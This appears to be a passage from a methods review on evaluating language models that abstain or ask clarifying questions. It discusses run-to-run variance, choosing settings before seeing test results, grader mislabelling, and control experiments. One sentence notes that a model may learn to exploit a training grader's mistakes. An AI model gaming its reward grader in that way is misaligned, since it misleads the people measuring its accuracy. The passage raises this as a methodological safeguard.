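Reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated with different random numbers. Che and colleagues repeated the training for their smaller model but not their larger one, so their results can't show whether the larger model's late recovery was due to its size or to luck. Pan and colleagues also relied on single runs.

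Repeating an experiment can leave some sources of variation untested. Dong and Shinnou split their data 100 times, which shows how much a threshold depends on the practice questions but not how much a model depends on its training run. Sun ran each scheduling request ten times, which shows how much the model's replies vary but not how much the results depend on the choice of requests.

Researchers should also fix their settings before they see the test results. Jain and colleagues picked two of their thresholds using the test questions, and Baan and colleagues reported each model's results with the best of three sets of instructions. Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before grading began and later listed nine departures from the plan, so readers can see which parts of the study followed it.

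Their experience also shows that graders can agree and still be wrong. The two people agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies they both graded, but both had mistakenly marked all 19 clarifying questions in that set as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and relabelled 247 of them, including 238 replies to incomplete questions. If those 238 had all stayed labelled as errors, the measured error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%.

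Software graders can make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. The study of doubt tokens checked its graders' judgments against a person's, but Gao and colleagues' phrase search counted some mixed replies as abstentions. The final test should also use a different grader from the one that supplied rewards in training, because a model may have learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes.

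### Results that would count against choosing first

The clearest evidence against a two-stage design would be a large test in which an ordinary model with a filter used the same amount of computation and had an equal or lower error rate than the two-stage design at every level of coverage. This evidence would be stronger if the test included questions that call for clarification, because a filter should be at a disadvantage on them.

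Researchers could also randomly reassign the selector's choices among the prompts, keeping the same number of answers, questions and abstentions. If the error rate among the remaining answers barely changed, the selector would be reducing errors only by answering less. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's abstentions removed only slightly more wrong answers than random abstentions would have.

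For designs in which the model asks the user questions, a useful control is to replace the user's reply with one that contains no new information. If accuracy improves just as much, the benefit comes from the model's second attempt rather than from the clarification.

A design might also reduce errors overall but do no better than declining questions at random on the errors the model repeats. This would be the case if it cut coverage by 30% and repeated errors by about the same amount. The design might still be useful for catching unstable errors, but its developers couldn't claim that it prevents confident ones.

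If choosing before writing removed the same errors as filtering afterward and withheld the same number of right answers, it would have no advantage in accuracy. It could still save computation when answers are long.
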